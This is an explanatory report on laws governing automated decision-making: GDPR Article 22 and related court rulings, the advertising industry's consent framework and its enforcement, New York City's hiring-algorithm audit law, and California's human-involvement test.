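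The Court held that Article 22 has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. It found the effects significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court concluded that producing a score is itself the decision when the score "plays a determining role" in the granting of credit.

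The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The three-way arrangement would then let SCHUFA and the bank avoid Article 22. SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation of the score, and the bank could not give one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

Under the authorities' reading in WP251, a bank employee who merely passed on the credit score's result would not have counted as human involvement, so the bank's decision would already have been automated. SCHUFA extends the rule to the company that supplied the score. A company that supplies scores can now be making automated decisions because of how its customers use them, which it may not be able to observe. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that ranks job applicants if employers hardly ever look below the top of the list, though the Court ruled only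 on credit scores.

The Court agreed with the Working Party that Article 22 contains a "prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody invokes it. This ended any argument that companies could wait for someone to object before complying.

The Court gave "solely" one short paragraph. It noted that everyone agreed SCHUFA's activity was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, and treated the condition as met for that reason. But profiling is not always solely automated, because it can include human participation, as the Working Party had pointed out. This gap in the reasoning did not affect the case, since the question from Wiesbaden already described the score as automated. The EU's highest court had now ruled on Article 22, seven years and seven months after the EU adopted the rule, without defining human involvement or discussing token gestures,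 authority or competence.

The judgment also created a new open term, "strongly". SCHUFA's score counted as an automated decision because lenders drew "strongly" on it, and Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that this was a factual finding by the German court. The result might differ for a bank that weighs the score against income, savings and an interview. It is unclear where the line falls between a score that determines the outcome in "almost all cases" and one that is one factor among several.

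Governments had the same difficulty with their own software. The Dutch finance ministry asked the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, how Article 22 applies to tools that select tax returns and benefit applications. The authority replied in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). In January 2025 a member of parliament asked whether the European interpretation in SCHUFA was stricter than that advice, and the government answered in a separate letter, Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025). If a human inspector follows up every file the software selects, the Working Party's approach suggests that the human involvement is meaningful. After SCHUFA, officials also have to ask whether the selection itself already harms the person selected.

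### What a company has to explain

The word "solely" may also determine whether a person can find out how the software reached its result. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited the right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions, partly on the basis of WP251. Metikoš (2023) disagrees in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three rulings. The Working Party had stated that people have this right for solely automated decisions but had not explicitly ruled it out for others, and Austria's data protection authority had granted such a request in 2020 for a decision that was not solely automated. Metikoš also objects that, in practice, software may play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and the person affected then gets no explanation.

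Where the right did apply, the Amsterdam court required Uber and Ola to disclose the factors behind a decision and their respective weight "at an aggregated level", a phrase from WP251. The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Trade secrets did not justify withholding everything.

The Court of Justice ruled on the same duty in Dun & Bradstreet Austria on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as too weak. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computing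 step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the outcome.

The company had also invoked trade secrets. The Court held that the company must submit the information it considers protected to the authority or court handling the case, which then weighs the interests on both sides. It also held that Austrian law could not, as a general rule, deny access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret.

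WP251 had already warned companies against using trade secrets as an excuse to refuse information, and that position still holds. It expected companies to give general information about how a system works and what consequences to expect, and did not read this right as a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The Court went further in Dun & Bradstreet, requiring a company to explain how it used a person's data to reach a particular result. But the Court's answer concerned decisions within Article 22, so it did not settle the disagreement between the Dutch court and the Austrian authority about decisions in which people take part.

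The Dutch data protection authority has since drafted guidelines on the right to an explanation of automated decisions. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the guidelines distinguish general explanations of the process from specific ones. Their stated purpose is to let people check the data, ask for human intervention and challenge the decision.

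### Newer definitions in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the British version. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament thus put the central idea of WP251 into statute, eight years after the Working Party drafted it as non-binding guidance. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires companies to consider how far a decision relies on profiling and lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

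The new British rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). A British company may now generally make solely automated decisions if it provides safeguards, and a strict prohibition remains mainly for sensitive data. The definition of human involvement now mostly determines whether a company must provide those safeguards, so a mistake about the reviewer's role is less likely to make the whole decision unlawful.

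The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, lists criteria for meaningful review in its draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the reviewer should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. This criterion adds detail to the Working Party's single word "competence".

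The ICO also rejected the argument that people are involved in a decision because a company's engineers designed the system and chose its rules, which WP251 did not address directly. According to the ICO, design happens before any real decision about a person, so it cannot directly influence a particular outcome. If design counted as involvement, no system would be solely automated, since people designed all of them.

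The ICO's draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), refers to inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement. The law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* calls CV screening and candidate ranking a "textbook example" of automated decision-making, and notes that many organisations use such tools without recognising that they trigger the duties that apply to it. The firm expected the final guidance later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow. New York City's lawmakers faced a similar problem in deciding how much an employer must rely on a hiring tool before their law applies.

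Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) is a more practical document. The Dutch authority discussed the draft with other European data protection authorities before consulting on it in March 2025. The draft draws on WP251, scientific literature, court decisions and the experience of the authority's own staff, and the authority remarks in it that scarce precedents make the task harder. The draft also uses the AI Act's duty of human oversight to explain a term in the GDPR, although the two have different legal roles. Human oversight is a product requirement for high-risk systems, while human involvement determines whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies at all.

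The authority published its guidance on 23 July 2025. Assessors must consider all relevant factors, not only the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The consultation draft had chapters on human factors, technology and design, process, and governance, according to the same source. This view is much broader than that of the 2018 guidelines, WP251, which are mostly about the individual reviewer. Under the Dutch text, the reviewer's screen, workflow and managers also matter, so an employer could appoint a competent person with full authority and still fall short because of how it organised the work.

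The Dutch guidance is one national authority's interpretation of an EU-wide rule, and another authority could set a different standard. Still, a company that operates from the Netherlands would be unwise to ignore the guidance after the Uber fine.

### The Commission's proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, the package whose AI half postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The proposal would have turned Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of circumstances in which companies may make them. It would also have let companies rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision, which would have overturned the Working Party's narrow reading of "necessary". It would have kept the word "solely" without defining it.

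Critics objected to the change in structure, although both versions permit automated decisions on the same three grounds. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) opposed the shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, also saw a move away from a general ban. Industry groups welcomed the clarification. The critics have the better argument on the contract exception, because that exception would give companies an easy reason not to involve a person at all. The definition of human involvement would then matter much less.

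Member states appear to have dropped the redesign of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) lists it among the amendments that seem to have disappeared from the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft dated 20 February 2026 that went to national officials for discussion a week later. The Council was still negotiating, so the change could return.

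Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI half of the package on 7 May 2026, but by June the GDPR half still lagged behind. Truth on the Market, which favours looser rules, argues in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that new wording would not be enough, because the authorities that have read the GDPR broadly since 2018 would also interpret any new exemptions, and would probably read them narrowly.

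## Consent under the GDPR: an industry framework and the first large fine

Consent is one of three grounds on which the GDPR permits automated decisions, and one of six on which a company may use personal data. Online advertising depends on consent more than most businesses do because an older law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires a website to get it before storing or reading information on a visitor's device. This information includes advertising cookies, small files that let an advertiser recognise the same browser on different sites. The directive uses the GDPR's definition of consent, a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes, expressed by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it.

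The GDPR requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and its preamble says that a pre-ticked box is not consent. But a web designer cannot tell from those four adjectives whether an "accept" button needs a "reject" button beside it, how many companies one click may cover, or whether a site may turn away visitors who refuse.

### Two readings on the same day

The advertising industry used the two years between the GDPR's adoption and its application date to prepare. According to IAB's *The Implications of the New European GDPR* (2017), a presentation by the American trade body for online advertising, the data protection authorities ran "FabLabs", workshops where industry and civil society could test views on subjects the authorities planned to cover in guidance. IAB Europe, a Brussels federation representing about 5,000 companies, formed a working group on the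 GDPR. According to Rijo's *Explaining consent management platform* (2026), work on a technical standard for consent began in February 2017 and involved more than 70 member companies.

On 28 November 2017, the authorities adopted a first version of the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2017). The same day in London, IAB Europe (2017) presented its consent mechanism and released a working paper on the law behind it, *Consent* (2017), which it revised in September 2018.

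The Working Party and IAB Europe agreed on a good deal. According to a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2018), the Working Party's draft ruled out pre-checked boxes, silence and "merely proceeding with a service" as valid consent. IAB Europe told its members that inaction no longer counted as consent under the GDPR, and that many existing banners would not be enough to prove an affirmative act.

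The Working Party and IAB Europe disagreed about refusing access to people who do not consent. The Working Party gave the example of a photo-editing app that makes users agree to location tracking and behavioural advertising. Editing photos requires neither, so the consent is not freely given. IAB Europe held that private businesses may refuse access, and it had grounds for this. The GDPR requires authorities to take "utmost account" of conditions like these on access but does not forbid them. Under the ePrivacy Directive's preamble, a site may make its content conditional on accepting cookies, and Danish and Dutch regulators had said much the same. Still, the Working Party's example was a clear sign of how the authorities would read the GDPR.

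IAB Europe also told publishers they could ask for consent to all purposes at once. Under the GDPR's preamble, consent is presumed not to be freely given if people cannot agree separately to different uses of their data where that would be appropriate.

Neither disagreement delayed the standard. IAB Europe published draft specifications on 8 March 2018 and, after a 30-day consultation, released the Transparency and Consent Framework on 25 April, one month before the GDPR began to apply (IAB Europe, 2018).

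### From a visitor's click to an auction

The framework is a set of rules and a data format that let many companies share one person's consent choice. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Decision on the merits 21/2022 of 2 February 2022* (2022) describes how it fits into the automatic sale of advertising space. The sequence below combines that description with Rijo's technical account.

1. Each advertising company that wants to take part registers with IAB Europe. It picks from a standard list of purposes, such as measuring how well content performs, and names the legal basis it claims for each. IAB Europe publishes the registrations as the Global Vendor List.
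2. A website installs a consent tool, which the industry calls a consent management platform. When a visitor arrives, the tool should hold back the advertising scripts and look for an earlier choice stored on the device.
3. If there is none, the tool shows a pop-up and the visitor makes a choice.
4. The tool encodes the answer in the TC String, a line of characters that records a yes or no for each purpose and each company. It stores the string in a cookie on the visitor's device.
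5. The site offers its advertising space in an instant auction, known as real-time bidding. An exchange sends a request to hundreds of companies. The request can include the page's address, the device model, the visitor's location, year of birth and interests, and the consent signal.
6. Each company reads the string to check whether it has a legal basis to use the data. The highest bidder's advertisement appears on the page, all in under 200 milliseconds.

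An advertising company therefore treated consent as valid if the string had a yes in the right place. The company had no technical way to check how the website had obtained it. The Belgian authority later pointed out that a consent tool could write a false yes for every purpose and every company.

### What the pop-ups looked like

The best-known measurement is by Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*. Dark patterns are designs that steer people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. Over three days in September 2019, sixteen months after the application date, the researchers ran a program through the 10,000 most popular websites in Britain. It looked for the five most common consent tools and managed to read 680 pop-ups. The researchers then checked three conditions that they considered a legal minimum:

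- Consent has to be an explicit act. About a third of the sites (32.5%) accepted something less, and 16.8% treated simply visiting the site as consent.
- Rejecting everything must take no more clicks than accepting everything. Only 12.6% of sites met this condition, and half had no "reject all" button anywhere.
- No optional box may be ticked in advance. On 56.2% of the sites, at least one was.

Only 11.8% of the sites passed all three tests. Nouwens and colleagues call this a maximum because they did not check the colour of the buttons or the quality of the explanations. The sites that listed the companies receiving data named a median of 315. On sites that described those companies, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, about half an hour of reading.

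These figures cover one country and five products, and the study did not single out tools that followed IAB Europe's framework. Still, four of the five products had at least one site that passed, so a website could have set up a lawful pop-up with most of them. But some set-up wizards offered implied consent as an option even to customers who had said they had visitors from the EU.

In a second study, the same researchers tested whether design changes people's answers by giving 40 people in the United States a browser extension that showed them pop-ups in eight designs as they browsed. Taking "reject all" off the first page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Participants stayed on the first page in 93.1% of their interactions. The sample was small, young and partly drawn from one author's own contacts,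 so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Their direction fits a larger experiment by Utz and colleagues, summarised by Nouwens and colleagues, in which acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the options were ticked in advance.

The stored signal was also unreliable. According to the same summary, Matte and colleagues found that 12.3% of 1,426 sites sent a consent signal before the visitor had chosen anything.

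### Google's pre-ticked box

The first large fine under the GDPR concerned the screen on which people created a Google account while setting up an Android phone. The campaign group None Of Your Business complained to the French authority CNIL on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, and a second group, La Quadrature du Net, complained on 28 May. The CNIL inspected the process online in September and fined Google €50 million on 21 January 2019, less than eight months after the GDPR began to apply. City AM's *Google hit with €50m fine by French data regulator in GDPR battle* reported that this was the largest GDPR fine so far, though the maximum would have exceeded $4.3 billion.

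The EDPB's *The CNIL's restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019) reproduces the CNIL's reasons, which closely follow the GDPR's definition of consent. Users' consent was not informed, because Google scattered the details across several documents and some took five or six steps to reach. It was not unambiguous, because the setting for personalised advertising was behind a "More options" button and was already ticked. It was not specific, because users had to accept all of Google's purposes together to create an account.

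Google appealed to France's highest administrative court, which upheld the fine in June 2020 (Council of State, 2020). Google had argued that its method followed the CNIL's 2013 cookie recommendations, but the judges answered that those rested on the old data protection directive, which no longer applied. They added that the CNIL did not have to define exactly what Google should have done, because Google's duties followed directly from the GDPR. A company that relies on a regulator's guidance therefore bears the risk that the law behind it has changed.

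By then the Court of Justice of the EU had also ruled that a box ticked in advance does not give valid consent, because it involves no active behaviour by the user. The judgment, on 1 October 2019, came in a case that German consumer organisations had brought against the company Planet49. According to Nouwens and colleagues, the Court found that this was already the rule under the earlier law, so pre-ticked boxes had been unlawful all along. A few weeks before the judgment, more than half of the British pop-ups in their sample still had them.

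The Planet49 ruling left authorities to decide whether a cookie banner needs a "reject" button. The CNIL took up the question under the French rules on cookies. In December 2020 it fined two Google companies €60 million and €40 million and ordered them to tell visitors how to refuse cookies, according to CNIL's *Deliberation of the restricted committee No. SAN-2021-023 of 31 December 2021* (2021). *Cookiescanner* (2023) reports a further fine of €150 million because visitors could find the option to refuse only after clicking past the first screen.

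### The case against the framework

The framework ran into trouble early. The law firm Osborne Clarke points to a formal notice that the CNIL issued on 30 October 2018, six months after the launch. In 2019 campaigners and researchers in several countries filed nine complaints against IAB Europe. The Belgian authority led the case and issued its decision on 2 February 2022, with the agreement of the other authorities concerned.

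The decision covered two uses of data. One was the consent string, which the consent tool created and linked to the visitor without asking permission, even when the visitor refused consent. The authority found that IAB Europe shared responsibility for this processing and had no legal basis for it.

The other was the advertising that followed. Here Belgian Data Protection Authority examined the consent that the pop-ups collected and found it invalid:

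- Some of the standard purposes were unclear or even misleading.
- The pop-ups did not tell people which categories of data companies would collect.
- So many companies received the data that people would need a disproportionate amount of time to read about them.
- When someone withdrew consent, nothing notified the companies that already had the data.

The authority also rejected the framework's alternative to consent, "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without asking if its interests outweigh the person's. It fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to submit a plan and six months from approval to carry it out. The order came more than two years after Planet49 and required IAB Europe, among other things, to ban consent by default in its terms of use.

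IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court, a section of the Brussels Court of Appeal, which found procedural flaws in the decision and referred two questions to the Court of Justice. On 7 March 2024, the Court of Justice held in *Case C-604/22, IAB Europe* (2024) that the string is personal data when someone can link it to an identifier such as a device's address. It also held that an industry body which sets binding rules for such strings can be jointly responsible for them even if it never sees the data, subject to the Belgian court's check of the facts. That responsibility does not extend automatically to what advertisers do afterwards. IAB Europe warned in *CJEU Judgement of 7 March 2024 in TCF Case* (2024) that so broad a view of responsibility would make it harder for any organisation to develop standards in Europe.

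The Market Court gave its final judgment on 14 May 2025, and both sides announced a success. The table compares the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) with two statements from the federation: IAB Europe (2025) and *Three Takeaways For the TCF From This Week’s Belgian Market Court Ruling* (2025).

| Point | Belgian authority's reading | IAB Europe's reading |
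|---|---|---|
| The 2022 decision | Annulled on procedural grounds, but the Court endorsed the reasoning | Annulled, which shows that IAB Europe was right to appeal |
| The €250,000 fine | Confirmed | Absent from both statements |
| The consent string | IAB Europe is jointly responsible for it, as the authority had argued | IAB Europe is jointly responsible for the string and nothing more |
| The advertising that follows | The Court rejected the authority's view that IAB Europe is responsible | IAB Europe is not responsible, so the finding that the legal bases were invalid no longer stands |

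The complainants' lawyers, Debusseré and Roex, went further than the authority. In *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025*, they deny that the Court annulled the decision and count three annulled points, two of which were procedural defects that the Court repaired itself. The law firm Freshfields takes a middle position in *Brussels Market Court clarifies GDPR roles in AdTech* (2025), saying that the Court annulled the decision, then replaced it and endorsed most of the findings.

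The authority has the stronger case on the framework itself. The passages that Debusseré and Roex translate show that the Court found no legal basis for IAB Europe's handling of the string, and confirmed the breaches of the duties to inform people and to protect their data. IAB Europe's argument about the pop-ups has some merit, because the authority could fault it for invalid consent to advertising only if it was responsible for that advertising, and the Court found no evidence that it was. On the pop-ups, the Court decided only who was responsible for the processing, not whether the consent was valid. Seven years after the framework's launch, it was still undecided whether a person can give informed consent to several hundred companies with one click.

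### What the correction cost

The fine cost IAB Europe little. It was less than a thousandth of one percent of the European advertising revenue that depends on the consent signal, which Rijo estimates at €40–50 billion, although IAB Europe does not earn that revenue. Changing the framework was the larger burden. Version 2.1, in August 2020, was a response to the Planet49 judgment. Version 2.2, in May 2023, removed legitimate interest as a basis for building profiles and personalising advertising, rewrote the descriptions of the purposes, and required pop-ups to state on the first page how many companies were asking for consent. Websites and consent tools had until 20 November 2023 to adopt it, almost five and a half years after the GDPR began to apply. IAB Europe says that this version contained most of the changes in the plan it had agreed with the Belgian authority.

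The correction did much less for people whose data companies had already collected. The Belgian authority concluded that it could not order IAB Europe to erase all existing strings, because they were stored on users' devices, outside the federation's control. It left the removal of unlawfully collected data to websites and the providers of consent tools, none of which had taken part in the case.

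The authorities had spoken against much of this practice before it began. The legislators ruled out pre-ticked boxes in 2016. The Working Party repeated this in guidelines of November 2017, five months before the framework came out, and added that companies would probably need consent for most online tracking. The framework still let them claim legitimate interest for advertising profiles until 2023. Guidelines alone evidently did not persuade the industry, and the fines came too late to stop the practice from spreading. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness*, a 2023 review, cites a manual check of 300 news sites, 297 of which used dark patterns.

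The framework is now harder to avoid than when it was new. Since January 2024, Google has required websites that show its advertisements in Europe to use a consent tool it has certified. The vendor list had 953 companies in October 2026, according to *Global Vendor List* (Rijo, 2026). The 2017 disagreement over refusing access also continues, now over sites that let visitors choose between paying and accepting tracking. On these sites, 99.9% of visitors consent, while between 0.16% and 7% want tracking, according to *Explaining consented data* (Rijo, 2026). The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concludes that much innovation in the market has grown "misaligned" with the aims of EU privacy law, and that AI could make the problem worse.

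## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone or with only token human involvement. New York City's hiring law, as worded, covers more. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) applies to software based on machine learning, statistics or similar methods if an employer uses its scores or recommendations to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about whom to hire or promote. The law does not define how much assistance is substantial.

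The City Council passed the law on 10 November 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Penalties run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

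A bias audit compares a hiring tool's results for different groups. If a tool passes 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, the selection rates are 48% and 47%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives women an "impact ratio" of 0.979. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a low ratio can publish the result and keep using the tool, although it may face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

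### How the city defined "substantially assist"

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, proposed its first rules on 23 September 2022, just over three months before the law was due to take effect. It published a second draft on 23 December and adopted the final text in April 2023. Under the final rule, a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement only if the employer does one of three things:

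- relies solely on the tool's output, "with no other factors considered";
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
- uses the output to "overrule conclusions derived from other factors including human decision-making".

Suppose a firm is hiring a bookkeeper. Software scores every applicant out of 100, a recruiter rates every CV and a manager marks a short work test. The firm's written policy sets how much each score counts, and the applicant with the highest total gets the job.

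| Criterion | Weight | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software score | 30% | 90 | 40 |
| Recruiter's rating | 35% | 70 | 75 |
| Manager's mark | 35% | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 100% | 76 | 64.5 |

Both raters preferred B, but the software scored A so much higher that A wins. The firm considered other factors and gave the software the smallest weight, so it has a good argument that it needs no audit and owes the applicants no notice. An inspector might reply that the software's score overrode the raters' preference. The firm could answer that nobody had reached a conclusion before adding up the totals. The law does apply, however, to a competitor that buys the same software and interviews the ten top scorers without considering anything else.

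A tool can fall outside the law even if no person takes part in the decision. If the firm replaced the two human ratings with years of experience and a typing test, the software would still carry the smallest weight, so the law would not cover the tool. Under the GDPR, the same process would count as solely automated.

DCWP's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), came out on 29 June 2023, six days before enforcement began. It repeats the phrase "substantially assists or replaces" without explaining it, and tells employers that they must comply if a tool will "substantially help them assess or screen candidates" at any stage. A personnel manager who read only the FAQ would probably think the law covered the bookkeeping software. The FAQ is clearer on other points, such as that the law does not cover searching a bank of CVs for people to invite, because those people have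 not applied for a job.

### Who asked for the narrower wording

The September draft already had the three-part structure, but it also covered outputs that "overrule or modify" other conclusions, as quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *Comments Regarding Proposed Rules to the Use of Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022). The words "or modify" would have greatly weakened the bookkeeping firm's position, since the software plainly modified the result.

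The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected in October. In its *Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), it asked the city to delete the whole clause about overruling or, failing that, to strike "or modify". DCWP removed those words in its second draft, the *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022). The department attributed its changes to issues raised in the comments and explained this one only as a way to keep the definition "focused". It did not name the Chamber, so the match suggests the Chamber's influence but does not prove it.

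The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Proposed Rules, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023) went further and urged the city to drop both the weighting clause and the overruling clause, so that the law would cover only tools on which an employer relies entirely. It also asked for an exemption for automated CV searches. The city refused both requests. Granting the first would have limited a law about "assisting" decisions to cases where the tool made the decision.

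Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that advises employers, complained that the draft used such general concepts that its clients could not tell which software it covered. The payroll and personnel software company ADP welcomed the three-part test because it confined the law to cases where the tool was the primary factor. The hospital group NYU Langone objected to the ten-day notice rather than the definition. In a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), it reported receiving 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year and said it could not process that many without data analytics.

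The critics' letters are in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023). Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted that employers would describe every use of an algorithm as part of a "holistic inquiry" in which no factor outweighs the rest. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group, warned that employers could call the output a recommendation even if staff "rubber-stamp or hesitate to contradict" it. The center proposed covering any tool whose output is an important or significant factor in the decision. BABL AI, an algorithm auditor, wrote that in its experience companies very rarely deploy software in any of the three ways the rule describes. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, wrote that very few organisations measure how much weight they give a tool's output.

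BABL AI and Credo AI stood to gain customers from a broader law, but Credo AI's point is still the most damaging one. The weighting clause depends on a number that most employers have never calculated, and an employer who has to produce one after the fact can choose a convenient figure. The statute's wording also partly favors the critics. It describes exempt tools, such as spreadsheets and spam filters, as ones that do not even "support" a decision, which suggests that the Council had a wide range of software in mind.

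The department moved toward the critics' position on other points. It barred auditors with a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, although ADP wanted companies to be able to use their own staff. In the final rule, it also widened the definition of machine learning by dropping a condition that the software's makers must have refined it with training and testing data or a similar technique. More kinds of software could then qualify, but only if the employer used them in one of the three ways.

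### Two delays

The law took effect on 1 January 2023, before the city had final rules. The department had already postponed enforcement to 15 April because of the volume of comments, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles. It later postponed enforcement again to 5 July, so employers' duties under the law went unenforced for six months.

Lobbying affected the calendar too. Seyfarth Shaw had asked for at least 90 days between the final rules and enforcement, ADP for 180 days, and the Chamber for a year. The city allowed about three months. Enforcement began almost twenty months after the Council's vote. The department settled the meaning of "substantially assist" in about seven of those months, between its first draft in September 2022 and the final rule in April 2023.

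### How many employers published an audit

In September 2023 the journalist Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that searches and tips from lawyers and auditors had turned up published audit results from only five companies. That autumn, researchers working with Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society ran a larger search for *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 students look through the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. The sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs.

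| Employers | Number | Published audits | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York City jobs open | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such jobs open | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. The researchers rightly do not conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that the three-part test leaves its tool outside the law, or may send its notices by email. On the other hand, it may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, may have hidden the report on its website, or may have read the results and decided to keep them private. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, so the absence of a published audit is evidence of neither compliance nor breach. The researchers call this "null compliance".

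The employers' answers show how much depends on the definition. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Another company published an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the tool was not covered. Some statements that students found told applicants that the company did not rely "solely" on software. That alone does not exempt a company, because the law also covers a tool that is given more weight than any other criterion.

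The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but in a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer has good reason to withhold a bad result. The researchers put the theoretical maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The pattern is what one would expect if employers hid bad results, though the researchers can't prove that they did.

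### The Comptroller's audit

The department was better placed than the students to find out which employers used covered tools, but it seems to have learned little more. In December 2025 New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

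These were potential violations, and the difficulty the Cornell researchers described applies to them too. Still, a gap of 17 to 1 is hard to explain by differences of legal opinion. The law most needs to reach employers that do not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, but according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, these were the cases where the department struggled most.

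Complaints could not make up for this. According to the FAQ, complainants should give the name and type of the tool, which applicants will rarely know unless the employer has told them. Calling the city's 311 helpline might not have helped either, since 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place, according to a guide by N'dure. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports, and made 13 recommendations.

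The city promised to adopt most of the state audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In early 2026, law firms and consultants warned employers to expect stricter enforcement, but there is little public sign that the rules themselves have changed. In August 2026, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still had only the 2023 rule and FAQ, along with a notice that enforcement "will begin" on 5 July 2023.

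The three-part definition therefore remains in place, but mainly because hardly anyone has tested it. The Comptroller examined how the department enforced the rule, not whether the rule matched the statute. The Cornell researchers propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it, which would remove much of the employer's discretion.

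### California's test of the person

California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, kept the question of human involvement but asks about the person instead of the software's weight. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology, which are separate from the state's frontier AI law, apply when a business uses such technology to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making in significant matters such as jobs, credit and housing. A tool substantially replaces people if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

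- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

These conditions closely resemble the European data protection authorities' 2018 reading of the GDPR, but in California they are binding. A business that doesn't meet them must tell people about the technology before using it, explain its decisions on request and, with some exceptions for hiring, let people opt out.

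California's rules would cover the bookkeeping firm in some cases where New York's law would not, and not cover it in others where New York's law would apply. If the firm simply hired whoever had the highest total, nobody would have analysed the software's score, so California's rules would apply however small the score's weight. If the manager understood what the score measured, studied it alongside the other results and could choose B, California's rules would not apply, even if the score made up 60% of the total and so brought the firm under New York's law.

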